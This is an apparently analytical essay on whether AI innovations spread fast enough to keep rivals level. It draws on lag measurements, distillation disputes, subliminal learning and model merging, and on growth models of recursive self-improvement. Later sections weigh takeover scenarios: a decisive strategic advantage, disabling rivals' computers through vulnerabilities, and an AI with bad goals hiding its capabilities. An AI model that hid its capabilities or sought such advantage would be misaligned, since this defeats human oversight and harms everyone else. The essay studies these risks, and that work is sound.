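Reverse engineering would also be harder. A competitor can buy a phone and take it apart, but customers who use an AI over the internet see only its answers, because the program stays on the owner's computers. Those answers may still reveal something about how to build a similar AI. But if the leader sells nothing and uses its discoveries only to improve itself, as UberTool did with its best tools, rivals won't even have the answers to study.

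An AI project that buys its chips from the same factories as its competitors can't stop those factories from using what they learn to make better chips for the competitors. To prevent this, the project would have to make its own chips, and a chip factory is very expensive to build and run alone.

In another respect, leaks between AIs could be far worse for the leader than any Mansfield measured. If a spy had stolen the plans for the TEA laser, the buyers would still have lacked the skill to make it work. But an AI's skills, including those nobody can put into words, are stored in its program and data. Someone who steals a complete copy gets all of them and needs only suitable computers to run it. The thief may not understand how the AI works and may find it hard to improve, but an AI that can do research can help with both. A single theft could remove a lead that human imitators would have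 needed years to close.

AIs might also have much more absorptive capacity than human firms. A firm has to hire experts and wait for them to learn a new field, while an AI that had already studied most of science could read a rival's paper and start work at once. It would still need to run experiments, and it might have trouble adapting the idea if its design was very different from the rival's. But it would not have to wait for a new generation of engineers to train, a delay that is part of why technologies have taken decades to reach some countries.

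All this makes it hard to say how long the lag would be. Comin and Hobijn's finding that newer technologies spread faster gives Hanson some support, because it suggests the lag could shrink further as economies change. But the studies all come from a world where output takes years or decades to double, so a rival that learns the leader's methods a year late and needs a few more years to copy them can still stay in business. If growth became as fast as Hanson expected, even the one-year leaks Mansfield found would be far too slow to keep competitors close, unless leaks sped up by about as much as growth did.

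## How fast innovations spread between AI systems and their developers

AI developers now offer a more direct test of Hanson's question than steel mills or drug companies do. Many of them build similar systems, and researchers run those systems on the same tests, so we can measure how long a follower takes to reach the leader's earlier level. But this only partly answers Hanson's question, which was whether one AI's discoveries would spread to other AIs. So far, people have made most of the discoveries and carried them from one developer to another. What one AI system learns might still be hard to transfer to another, even if their developers copy each other within months.

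### How far behind the followers are

Much of the evidence compares closed models with open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold everything the model has learned. Customers can use a closed model only through a service its developer controls. The developer of an open-weight model releases the weights, so anyone can download, run and change the model.

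In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. For each day from January to late May, they took the best open-weight model available and looked for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier.

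The word "clearly" matters a lot here. Test scores are uncertain, so Edwards and Emberson recalculated them many times from random samples of the results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these trials. When they required its best-estimate score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. The gap in scores suggests a similar lag. It averaged 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Six or seven months is probably a fairer estimate of how long a follower takes to actually match the leader.

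Even that estimate of the lag may be too short. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more for public tests. The index also leaves out any model that a leading firm has not released. But the lag has not grown much. Epoch's earlier estimate by a similar method, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared open-weight and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese firm Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months before. AISI also ran models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2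 got as far as a closed model nearly seven months older. For most of 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so the gap has narrowed.

AISI put less weight on the simulated attack because it has fewer tests of that kind and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It also warned that GLM-5.2 had caught up only with closed models from before April 2026. That month, two new closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had recorded.

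How far Chinese developers trail American ones depends on which skills are tested. In May, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on important general tests, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Axios took this as a sign of how quickly a lead can shrink. But when AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3 on offensive cyber tasks, it was well behind the leading American models, although ahead of GLM-5.2, as The Decoder reported. Kimi K3's general scores therefore did not refute Amodei's estimate, which was only about cyber capabilities.

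The lag also depends on what is being copied. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese firm DeepSeek had a capable open one four months later, though it did not fully catch up. Reasoning models work through a problem in writing before they answer, which proved much easier to imitate than GPT-4's enormous training run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

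### How often the lead changes hands

If innovations spread quickly, no one should keep the lead for long. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 had the highest score on its index for 352 days. Seventeen models then held the lead in turn up to June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks.

Epoch was counting models, and a new leader often came from the same firm as the old one, so the race between firms was less close than it sounds. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and then its o1 led for another 98, which kept the company ahead for more than six months. In 2025 it led for nearly six months again with a series of models, from o3 in April to GPT-5 Pro in October. Some of the other changes in the lead depend on score differences too small to be reliable.

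The group of leaders is also small. Epoch AI found that every model to top the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

These lags are shorter than the ones Mansfield found, since his manufacturers usually needed about a year just to learn how a rival's product worked. Hanson was right that a leader in AI would have trouble staying far ahead of everyone. But followers have mostly matched what the leaders could do earlier, and very few have overtaken them. A leader that stays six months ahead for years doesn't fit Yudkowsky's scenario of one project outgrowing the world, but it will still have a six-month lead when leads start to matter more.

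### Papers, people and existence proofs

Innovations still spread in the traditional ways, as researchers publish papers, talk to friends at other companies and change jobs. An open-weight release gives any competitor a finished model to study or build on. A thief who copied a closed model's weights could do the same with that model.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers whether these channels are enough for a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power to keep up. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, even though little information was public. Similarly, several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's, some with several times less computing power.

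When a rival succeeds, a developer learns that the method can work, even if the rival explains nothing. The developer can then put far more money and staff into an approach that had looked risky. Hanson expected the same in the race he imagined to emulate a brain. The leader can't keep its success secret if it wants to sell the product.

Knowledge also flows back to the leader. Large companies read the academic literature, study open-weight models and hire researchers from smaller rivals, often at much higher pay. Epoch estimated that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If every company learns the same technique, they all improve, but a company with ten times the computing power of its rivals keeps that advantage. Spillovers therefore let followers keep up with general progress without necessarily narrowing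 the gap with the leader.

### Learning from a rival's answers

A newer channel is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones. They can also do it with a competitor's model by sending it many questions and training on the replies.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges. That same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee in a letter that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs". The letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese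 firms of stealing their data*, also claimed that Chinese firms had moved on from collecting models' written reasoning to combining generated data with large-scale cleaning and further training on which answers are better.

The NSA, CISA and FBI went further in September. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six Chinese firms and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies said distillation had made development significantly faster and cheaper.

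All of these accusers have an interest in the matter, and China has rejected their claims. American developers have also faced accusations of training on other people's work without permission. Some of the copying also goes from China to the United States. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a *South China Morning Post* report that the American company Thinking Machines had used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

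It is harder to say how much distillation helps. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on threats, called the gains "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company could not measure them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. The AI newsletter Interconnects argued that distillation from American models could have contributed only a little to Moonshot's Kimi K3, and that Moonshot succeeded mainly by applying known methods well, such as collecting data and scaling up training.

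Epoch AI took a position between these views. It guessed that distillation could cut the computing power a follower needs severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Distillation takes fairly little text. Developers can distil DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. But a model that learns from another's answers may do well on popular tests and less well elsewhere. To reason reliably in many settings, it usually also needs reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and the follower has to build and pay for that itself.

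The agencies may be right that six firms relied heavily on distillation, and Interconnects may be right that distillation doesn't explain the best of the resulting models. This seems the most reasonable reading, since a company that could only distil could not have come as close to the leaders as Moonshot did.

### What slows the followers down

Limited computing power is the largest obstacle. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the developer of GLM-5.2) combined. Developers use most of their computing power for experiments rather than final training runs. Copying doesn't remove the need for experiments, because a follower that hears about a new method still has to find out which details make it work with its own data. MiniMax and Zhipu also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which suggests that they can't simply copy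 other developers' results.

The follower then has to train a new model, and Epoch used three months as an example of how long that takes. Even a developer that learned everything about a rival's model on the day of its release would be three months late, and the rival would have moved on by then. If training takes three months, a measured lag of four to seven months leaves only one to four months for finding out what the leader did. Better spying or faster publication could shorten that period, but the lag would still include the training time.

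Some methods also help rich developers more than poor ones. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, outperforms older designs by more as computing power grows, so a small developer with less computing power can gain less than a large one from the same paper. Cohen and Levinthal explained why firms need prior knowledge to use leaked ideas, and AI developers also need enough hardware.

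Secrecy can close some of the channels. A company can ban suspicious accounts or hide a model's written reasoning, although Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy records of legitimate customers' conversations. The surest protection is not to offer the model at all. Anthropic came close to this in April 2026, when it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, but at first let only selected partners use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities that June, over 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos, and that AI seems to be the reason.

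If so, the model made software safer for a great many people while giving would-be imitators few of its answers to learn from. Hanson's question does not cover this arrangement, in which the leader keeps its method and shares or sells what it makes.

The leader might also use its best models to speed up its own research. In April 2026 Epoch thought the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. A company with more computing power can run more of these AI researchers, so its lead could grow even if the difference in computing power stayed the same. This is Yudkowsky's feedback loop at the level of a company, and the lags measured so far are not much help in predicting how it would turn out.

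### What one model can teach another

Yudkowsky thought that someone would have to design a language before AIs could share what they had learned. Language models already had one, because they learn from human writing and produce more of it. One model can write down a fact, a proof or a worked example for another to read or train on. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using software, can also save programs and instructions in a shared library. Any other agent that can run the programs or read the instructions can then use them, even if a different developer built it.

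DeepSeek's own distillation of R1, published in January 2025, shows how much can pass between models through text. DeepSeek had R1 write out solutions, then used them to train models from the Qwen2.5 family, which Alibaba had developed separately. Most of these models were much smaller than R1. Epoch AI collected their scores on three tests: AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition; MATH, a set of generally easier competition problems; and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

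| Model | Size (billions of weights in use at once) | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student scored fairly close to its teacher. The smallest kept most of the teacher's score on the easier mathematics but lost more than half of it on the other two tests. So a model with different weights and a different history can learn a great deal from another's answers if it is large enough. It has to build its own concepts from examples rather than receive the teacher's in the form the teacher stores them, and it misses anything the teacher never writes down.

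Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found an exception in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls and had it write only sequences of numbers, then removed any that didn't follow the required format. A human reader would see nothing about owls in the remaining numbers. But after they trained a fresh copy of the original model on them, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

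This generally worked only when the teacher and the student came from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical reason. If two networks start from the same weights, a small step that makes one imitate the other's outputs, on any subject, also tends to pull its weights towards the other's. In a small test with networks that recognise handwritten digits, the teacher and student needed the same random starting weights as well as the same design.

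This partly supports Yudkowsky's example of the two AIs and the apple, since networks that learn separately do develop different internal codes. But the example does not cover the now very common practice of training one base model and then adapting many copies of it. These copies already share an internal code, and they can pass on habits without anyone intending it.

Model merging also depends on the models having a common starting point. Suppose one team trains a copy of an open-weight model to write better programs, and another team trains a second copy to translate. Averaging the two sets of weights, number by number, often produces a single model with some of both skills. Researchers have done this with image models and language models. It works because a given weight still has much the same role in each copy. In models that started separately, weights in the same position can have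 completely unrelated roles, so a simple average is usually useless. Most large language models from different companies started separately, so their developers can't combine them this way.

The remaining method is to connect the internal states of two models directly. A developer can leave both models unchanged and train a small extra network to translate the first model's internal signals into signals the second can use. Developers commonly connect a vision model to a language model this way so that the language model can process images, which shows that translation between different internal codes is possible. But each pair of models needs its own translator, and developers have had little reason to train one for two language models that were trained on nearly the same text and contain mostly the same knowledge. They usually train the next model largely from scratch. It is therefore still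 unclear how well this method would work between two advanced AIs that had each made a discovery the other had not.

### How the predictions of 2008 have held up

Hanson and Yudkowsky made several side predictions that later events can test, but people who have checked them disagree about how well each did.

| Question | What they expected | What has happened so far |
|---|---|---|
| Which comes first? | Hanson: probably ems. Yudkowsky: AI. | AI is far ahead, and nobody has emulated a human brain. |
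| Would Cyc's hand-written knowledge be useful? | Hanson: it was promising. Yudkowsky: it understood almost nothing about the world. | Language models have overtaken it without using it. |
| How important is computing power? | Hanson: very. Yudkowsky: good algorithms matter more, and a 2008 desktop could probably run a human-level mind. | Progress has needed huge increases in computing power. |
| Would designs become more alike? | Hanson: yes. Yudkowsky: he saw little sign of it. | Most leading models are transformers. |
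| Would improvements spread? | Hanson: yes. Yudkowsky: they would mostly stay in one AI. | Developers copy them within months. |
| Could AIs exchange learned content? | Hanson: yes, with common standards. Yudkowsky: only with great difficulty. | They can through text or a shared base model, but rarely in any other way. |

Hanson was more accurate on most of the questions about how innovations spread, though Yudkowsky was more accurate about what kind of machine would come first. The row on computing power is also relevant to spreading, because a project that needs vast numbers of chips is hard to hide and has to buy them from suppliers who also serve its rivals.

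Yudkowsky's defenders reasonably object that computing power was of little use until people found algorithms that could exploit it, and that running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it. A laptop can now run a fairly capable language model, though not one of the best or one that keeps learning as a person does. Nobody can rule out that a much better algorithm would have worked on a 2008 computer, but Yudkowsky's prediction would have misled anyone who relied on it in the years since.

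Hanson was also only partly right about common standards. The field did standardise, but on a general architecture that learns from raw text, an approach he had dismissed, rather than on stores of knowledge like Cyc's.

A more basic problem is that both men often wrote too loosely for anyone to say what would have proved them wrong. Yudkowsky said that exchanging content would be hard before takeoff, Hanson said that it would become easier, and both can cite current models in support. Readers disagree most about the last row of the table. Those who favour Hanson point to merging and to developers who reuse parts of one model in another. Those who favour Yudkowsky answer that merging needs a common starting point and that companies discard most of what an old model has learned when they train a new one. Both descriptions are accurate. Hanson has the stronger case on whether a follower can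 end up with the leader's skills, and Yudkowsky on whether one mind can hand its thoughts directly to another.

### What remains of the architecture argument

Yudkowsky's claim that incompatible designs would keep improvements inside one AI has proved wrong for the AI built so far. Designs became more alike, as he had begun to accept by 2013. Human researchers also adapted improvements to new systems, so nobody had to wait for an AI that could do it. A better way of training transformers can help with speech, images and text, and any developer with enough hardware can try it. Distillation can transfer improvements even between models with different internal codes, because it needs only a model's answers.

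His argument could become stronger again if AIs start to redesign themselves. An AI that found a much better architecture might move away from the transformer, and the tools people use to inspect, merge and adapt transformers might not work on the result. If no human could understand its changes, rivals could learn only from its answers.

An AI that left the common design would give up some of what the rest of the industry produces, since today's chips and software suit the models that most people build. This was Hanson's point about autarky. The AI would leave only if its new design were good enough to make up for the loss. It might also want its own copies and later versions to share what they learn. That would be a reason to keep a common base among them, but not a reason to keep one that outsiders can use.

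A different architecture would not be enough to protect such an AI's lead if it sold its services widely. R1's student models learned from solutions that R1 had written out, and a rival could collect solutions from an AI of any design. To keep its discoveries to itself, the AI or its owner would have to restrict who could see its work, and would lose customers as a result. This barrier would last only as long as someone chose to maintain it, whereas Yudkowsky expected incompatible code to keep improvements from spreading whatever anyone wanted.

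## When a lead grows faster than others can copy it

A follower that is always four months behind may be almost level with the leader or far outclassed, depending on how much the leader improves in four months. Leaks that are fast by the standards of today's AI industry could still be too slow to stop a self-improving AI from pulling far ahead.

### A fixed lag

Suppose the leader's ability doubles at regular intervals, and the follower reaches each level a fixed time later. The leader's advantage is then

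2<sup>(lag ÷ doubling time)</sup>

| The leader doubles every | One day behind | One week behind | One month behind | Four months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| year | 1.002 | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.26 |
| month | 1.02 | 1.17 | 2 | 16 |
| week | 1.10 | 2 | about 20 | over 100,000 |

Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months for open-weight models in 2026. If ability doubles yearly, a leader with a four-month lead is 26% ahead, which a rival might make up with better staff or more hardware. Each halving of the doubling time squares the ratio of the leader's ability to the rival's, so if ability doubles weekly, a rival can't make up the difference with its own resources.

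This is awkward for Hanson, who expected the next economy to double every week to every month. At that speed, followers with today's lags would be at least 16 times behind, so the competitive world he predicted would require lags to shrink along with doubling times. Lags might shrink, since newer technologies have spread faster than older ones. In Yudkowsky's scenario, rivals would need far shorter lags to keep up. By Hanson's estimate, that scenario required about sixty doublings in a week, which would make a rival one day behind nearly 400 times less able than the leader. To stay within a factor of two, the rival would have to be less than three hours behind.

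These figures are hard to interpret because ability has no natural unit. A company can easily count how many AI researchers it can run at once, but nobody knows what it means for one AI to be exactly twice as intelligent as another. The formula shows how a lead depends on the two speeds, but it is much less useful for estimating how large a real lead would be.

### When leaks grow with the gap

A follower usually has more to learn the further behind it is. A slightly richer model allows for this. It is only an illustration, and neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky proposed it. Let *L* be the leader's ability and *F* the follower's. The leader's research makes it grow at rate *g*, the follower's research makes it grow at rate *h*, and the follower also gains from leaks in proportion to the gap:

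d*L*/d*t* = *gL*

d*F*/d*t* = *hF* + *s*(*L* − *F*)

Here *s* is the speed of copying. If *s* is 3 a year and both sides stopped doing research, leaks alone would halve the gap in just under three months. If the leader's own research is faster than the follower's, the ratio *L*/*F* settles at

1 + (*g* − *h*)/*s*

At that ratio, leaks add just enough to the follower's growth for it to grow as fast as the leader. With *s* at 3, the leader ends up 1.1 times as able as the follower if its growth advantage is 0.3 a year, and 11 times as able if the advantage is 30 a year.

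Suppose the follower's own research would double its ability about once a year. With the smaller advantage, the leader doubles its ability about every eight months and is 10% ahead, which puts the follower about five weeks behind. With the larger advantage, the leader doubles its ability about every eight days and is eleven times as capable as the follower, but the follower is still only about four weeks behind. Measuring only the lag would therefore hide most of the difference between the two leads.

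The lead has no limit if *s* is zero, as it was between early humans and chimpanzees, or if *g* keeps rising while *s* and *h* stay the same. In the model, a follower eleven times behind can absorb the same share of the gap each month as one that is nearly level. Cohen and Levinthal's work on firms suggests that the follower further behind would understand much less of what it saw, so the model probably overstates how fast it would catch up.

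The model also gives a rough estimate of how slowly knowledge spreads between countries. In Yudkowsky's 2013 example, China grows at 8% a year as it catches up, while Australia grows at 3%. If Australia is four times as productive, and each would grow at 3% from its own research, then *s* is only about 0.017 a year. Copying would then be nearly 200 times slower than in the example above, but still fast enough to restrain a leader that grows by a few per cent a year. Very large gaps did open between civilisations that had almost no contact, such as those of Europe and the Americas before 1492.

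### Would AIs copy faster too?

Hanson's best reply is that AIs able to speed up research could also speed up copying. If *s* rises in step with *g*, the lead stays limited however fast everyone grows. For example, if *s* is always half of *g*, a follower that does no research of its own settles at no less than a third of the leader's level. So to keep pulling away, a leader needs discovery to speed up more than copying does.

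A follower who copies the leader has a large advantage because it can skip the leader's failures. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, interviewed two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public effort to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. A competitor who knows which ideas worked can save that time, and an AI could test many guesses about what the leader had done.

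A follower has to copy the leader's innovations with weaker AIs than the leader has. The leader can also use its best models internally for months before rivals see them, including to protect its secrets. However intelligent a follower's AIs are, they can't copy a discovery until they have some evidence of what it is.

Training time slows both the leader and the follower. Suppose that training takes three months for anyone, the leader does three months of research before each new model, and the follower needs two months to find out what the leader did. The leader then produces a model every six months, and the follower matches it five months later, before the next one appears. If AI makes the leader's research ten times faster, the leader produces a model every 3.3 months, and a follower that still needs two months to learn the method falls about one and a half models behind. If the follower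 also learns the method ten times faster, it stays about one model behind.

In this example, the follower is always less than two models behind, because the leader also has to wait for training. To get out of the follower's reach, the leader would need much larger gains from each model, or improvements that don't require a long training run. Yudkowsky expected the second kind when he imagined an AI rewriting its own code. Better ways of running an existing model would also avoid a long training run, but it is unclear how much they could improve it.

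### What makes growth feed on itself

The dispute is mostly about whether *g* would rise by itself. Yudkowsky described three possibilities, using his chain-reaction number *k*.

If *k* is well below 1, progress fizzles. This could happen if each gain in AI required exponentially more work, so that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one copy would. If *k* is just above 1, AI joins an economy that already grows exponentially and gradually makes it grow faster. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it. If *k* is well above 1 and the gains return quickly, one AI can undergo an intelligence explosion.

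The delay before one advance helps produce the next matters as much as the strength of the feedback. In the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, the multiplication factor *k* was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons arrived late, and the reaction couldn't sustain itself without them. With the same *k* from immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI research. Its model combines the strength of the feedback, the growing difficulty of each advance, and the delay before a better AI makes research more productive. New software can speed up research within days, while new chips may need a new factory first. Rivals therefore have much more time to copy a leader that improves through hardware.

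*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. In its models, progress can slow down even when AIs do all the research, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises quickly enough. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain, contrary to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine better than any human at designing machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

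Their condition uses elasticities, meaning the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Progress accelerates if

(effect of existing algorithms on new progress) + (effect of AI ability on new progress × effect of better algorithms on AI ability) > 1

Suppose algorithms become 1% more efficient. This directly raises the pace of further improvement by 0.4%. It also makes AIs 1% more able, which raises the pace by another 0.8%. The total increase is 1.2%, which is more than the initial 1%, so growth speeds up. If the direct effect is only 0.1%, the total is 0.9% and growth gradually slows.

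In industries from farming to semiconductors, the direct effect has been well below 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion about software in a 2025 study for the research group Forethought. So an explosion would depend on the extra loop through better AIs.

The condition describes a single system with no rivals, so its implications depend on whether that system is one company or the whole industry. If companies copy each other, one company's improvement speeds up research at all of them. The industry could then pass the threshold even though no company would pass it alone, and all the companies would accelerate together. This would be Hanson's competitive world at very high speed. A local takeoff requires one project's own feedback to be strong enough to pass the threshold, so Yudkowsky's point about how much of its own progress a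 project makes is relevant here too.

Acceleration may also be temporary. Suppose an AI splits its computing power equally between two kinds of computation. If AI researchers find a way to do one kind with almost no computing power, the AI becomes only about twice as efficient, and the other kind then limits progress. A leader might race ahead during such a spurt, then stall while its rivals copied its advances. With *s* at 3 a year, leaks would close 95% of the gap within a year, unless the leader had already used its lead to stop them.

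The need for chips could also stop a leader. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. In the extreme case, better algorithms are useless until the developer has enough computing power to use them. In that case, a project could improve its software in secret, but it would soon have to buy more chips from the same suppliers as everyone else.

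AI progress could also accelerate more narrowly. AIs might become superb at tasks with easily checked answers, such as making training code run faster, without becoming much better at medicine or politics. Better training code leads to better AI researchers, which could then improve the code further. The leader would be far ahead in algorithms but not necessarily in power over the rest of the world.

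### The advantage of being larger

Even if AIs shared every innovation, some would still have more hardware than others. One reader of the 2008 debate suggested that a large AI might keep pulling ahead even if it traded away all its innovations. This would happen if one large AI discovers more than several small ones with the same total hardware, perhaps because the small ones repeat each other's work. If ten small AIs each choose one of ten promising experiments at random, they will try only six or seven different ones on average. An AI with ten times as much hardware as each of them could run all ten.

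This could produce a local takeoff without any secrecy, but only under strong assumptions. Small AIs that already share their results could also share their plans, which would avoid most of the repetition. The large AI would also have to work well as a single mind. In Yudkowsky's most global scenario, large AIs can't pass information internally fast enough, so they split into parts with their own goals. He doubted this would happen. Human groups quarrel because evolution gave their members selfish interests, but the parts of a brain don't seem to have this problem.

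Money is a more ordinary advantage of size. Better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for chips and data that improve the AI further. Cunningham and colleagues think it's obvious that individual AI companies already benefit from this loop. A rival that copies the leader's algorithm does not get the leader's income. But AI companies still fund most of their spending with outside investment rather than revenue, which supports James Miller's point that investors can keep a promising follower in the race.

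The same loop could work for a country. Davidson and three economists published a general theory of such loops in 2026. In their theory, growth can sustain its own acceleration if higher output pays for enough computing power or data, even if the loop through better algorithms is too weak to sustain it alone. A country might therefore outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. For example, a country that produces a quarter of world output and grows at 30% a year, while everyone else grows at 3%, would produce 90% of world output after about 14 years.

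This would need a growth advantage that lasts much longer than the leads AI companies have had so far. Other countries would have 14 years to copy the leading country's methods, or to stop selling it the materials it needed. But copying the methods might not be enough. Poorer countries have often adopted new technologies without being able to afford to use them widely, and the same could happen with AI if it needed huge numbers of chips.

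### Gradual growth and decisive leads

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued for a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky expects. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports his prediction that world output, which currently doubles about every 25 years, will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

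His main reason is that somebody can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention a little earlier. Before there is an AI that is great at improving AI, there should be one that is mediocre at it, and people will already be using it. He also expects AIs to do much the same kind of AI research as people do, and companies could go on sharing that research. If so, the leader wouldn't make a sudden jump or a kind of discovery that others couldn't use.

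Yudkowsky often pointed to humans and chimpanzees as an example of a sudden jump. Christiano answered that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so a simple change might have made them much better at both. AI companies constantly look for useful abilities and are unlikely to miss such a large gain. This is a good reason to give the chimpanzee example less weight, but it is a weaker reason for abilities that companies don't know how to test for.

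Yudkowsky replied that regulators might keep useful AIs off the market, so that output barely rose before the end, and that an AI with bad goals might hide how capable it was. He also asked whether minds that thought a million times faster than people would still need a year and a half to design the next generation of computer chips. Past trends depended on human researchers, and he saw no reason for those trends to continue once the researchers were completely different.

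Progress can also be smooth and still have sudden effects. In the essay's example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes society completely. A rival six months behind on the same curve would be at about 115 when the leader reached 200, so only the leader would be beyond human range. Christiano could be right that progress is smooth, and one AI might still end up with abilities that no other had.

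Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder take control of the world. In *Superintelligence* he divided takeoffs into slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). He thought a fast takeoff would probably leave one project ahead, because its rivals were unlikely to be only hours or days behind. In a slow takeoff, several projects would have time to catch up. A moderate takeoff could have either result, and current lags of four to seven months fall within its timescale.

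How large a lead must be to be decisive depends on what the leader can do with it quickly. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it had very few at first and needed large factories to make more. An AI with brilliant plans might also have to wait for machines, which would give others time to copy or stop it. But a fairly small advantage in finding software vulnerabilities might be decisive if it let the leader disable its rivals' computers.

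An AI's lead might also start to grow while the AI still looked unimpressive and was worse than humans at some tasks. Yudkowsky pointed out that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding computer science, although it took an enormous amount of time. He guessed that an intelligence explosion would require an AI far more capable than a better optimising compiler, but significantly less capable than a very fast team of von Neumanns.

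### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimate that AI progress would reach self-sustaining acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive to meet that threshold.

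To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 and which scores 16 points lower. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues thought even that was very likely too high. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

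The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. It is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, but the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list range from 1.5 times, for the first stage of training small models, to ten times, for the whole process. With everything else unchanged, 1.5 would raise the threshold to about 42%, and ten would lower it to about 7%, below the 9% they calculated. The estimate of 2.5 times for the first stage of training the largest models would put it at about 18%. Research resources may also be growing faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

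In a note published by METR (2026), two of the researchers called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The return from each extra point is also probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Self-sustaining acceleration had probably not begun by the middle of 2026, but nobody had measured the feedback well enough to be confident.

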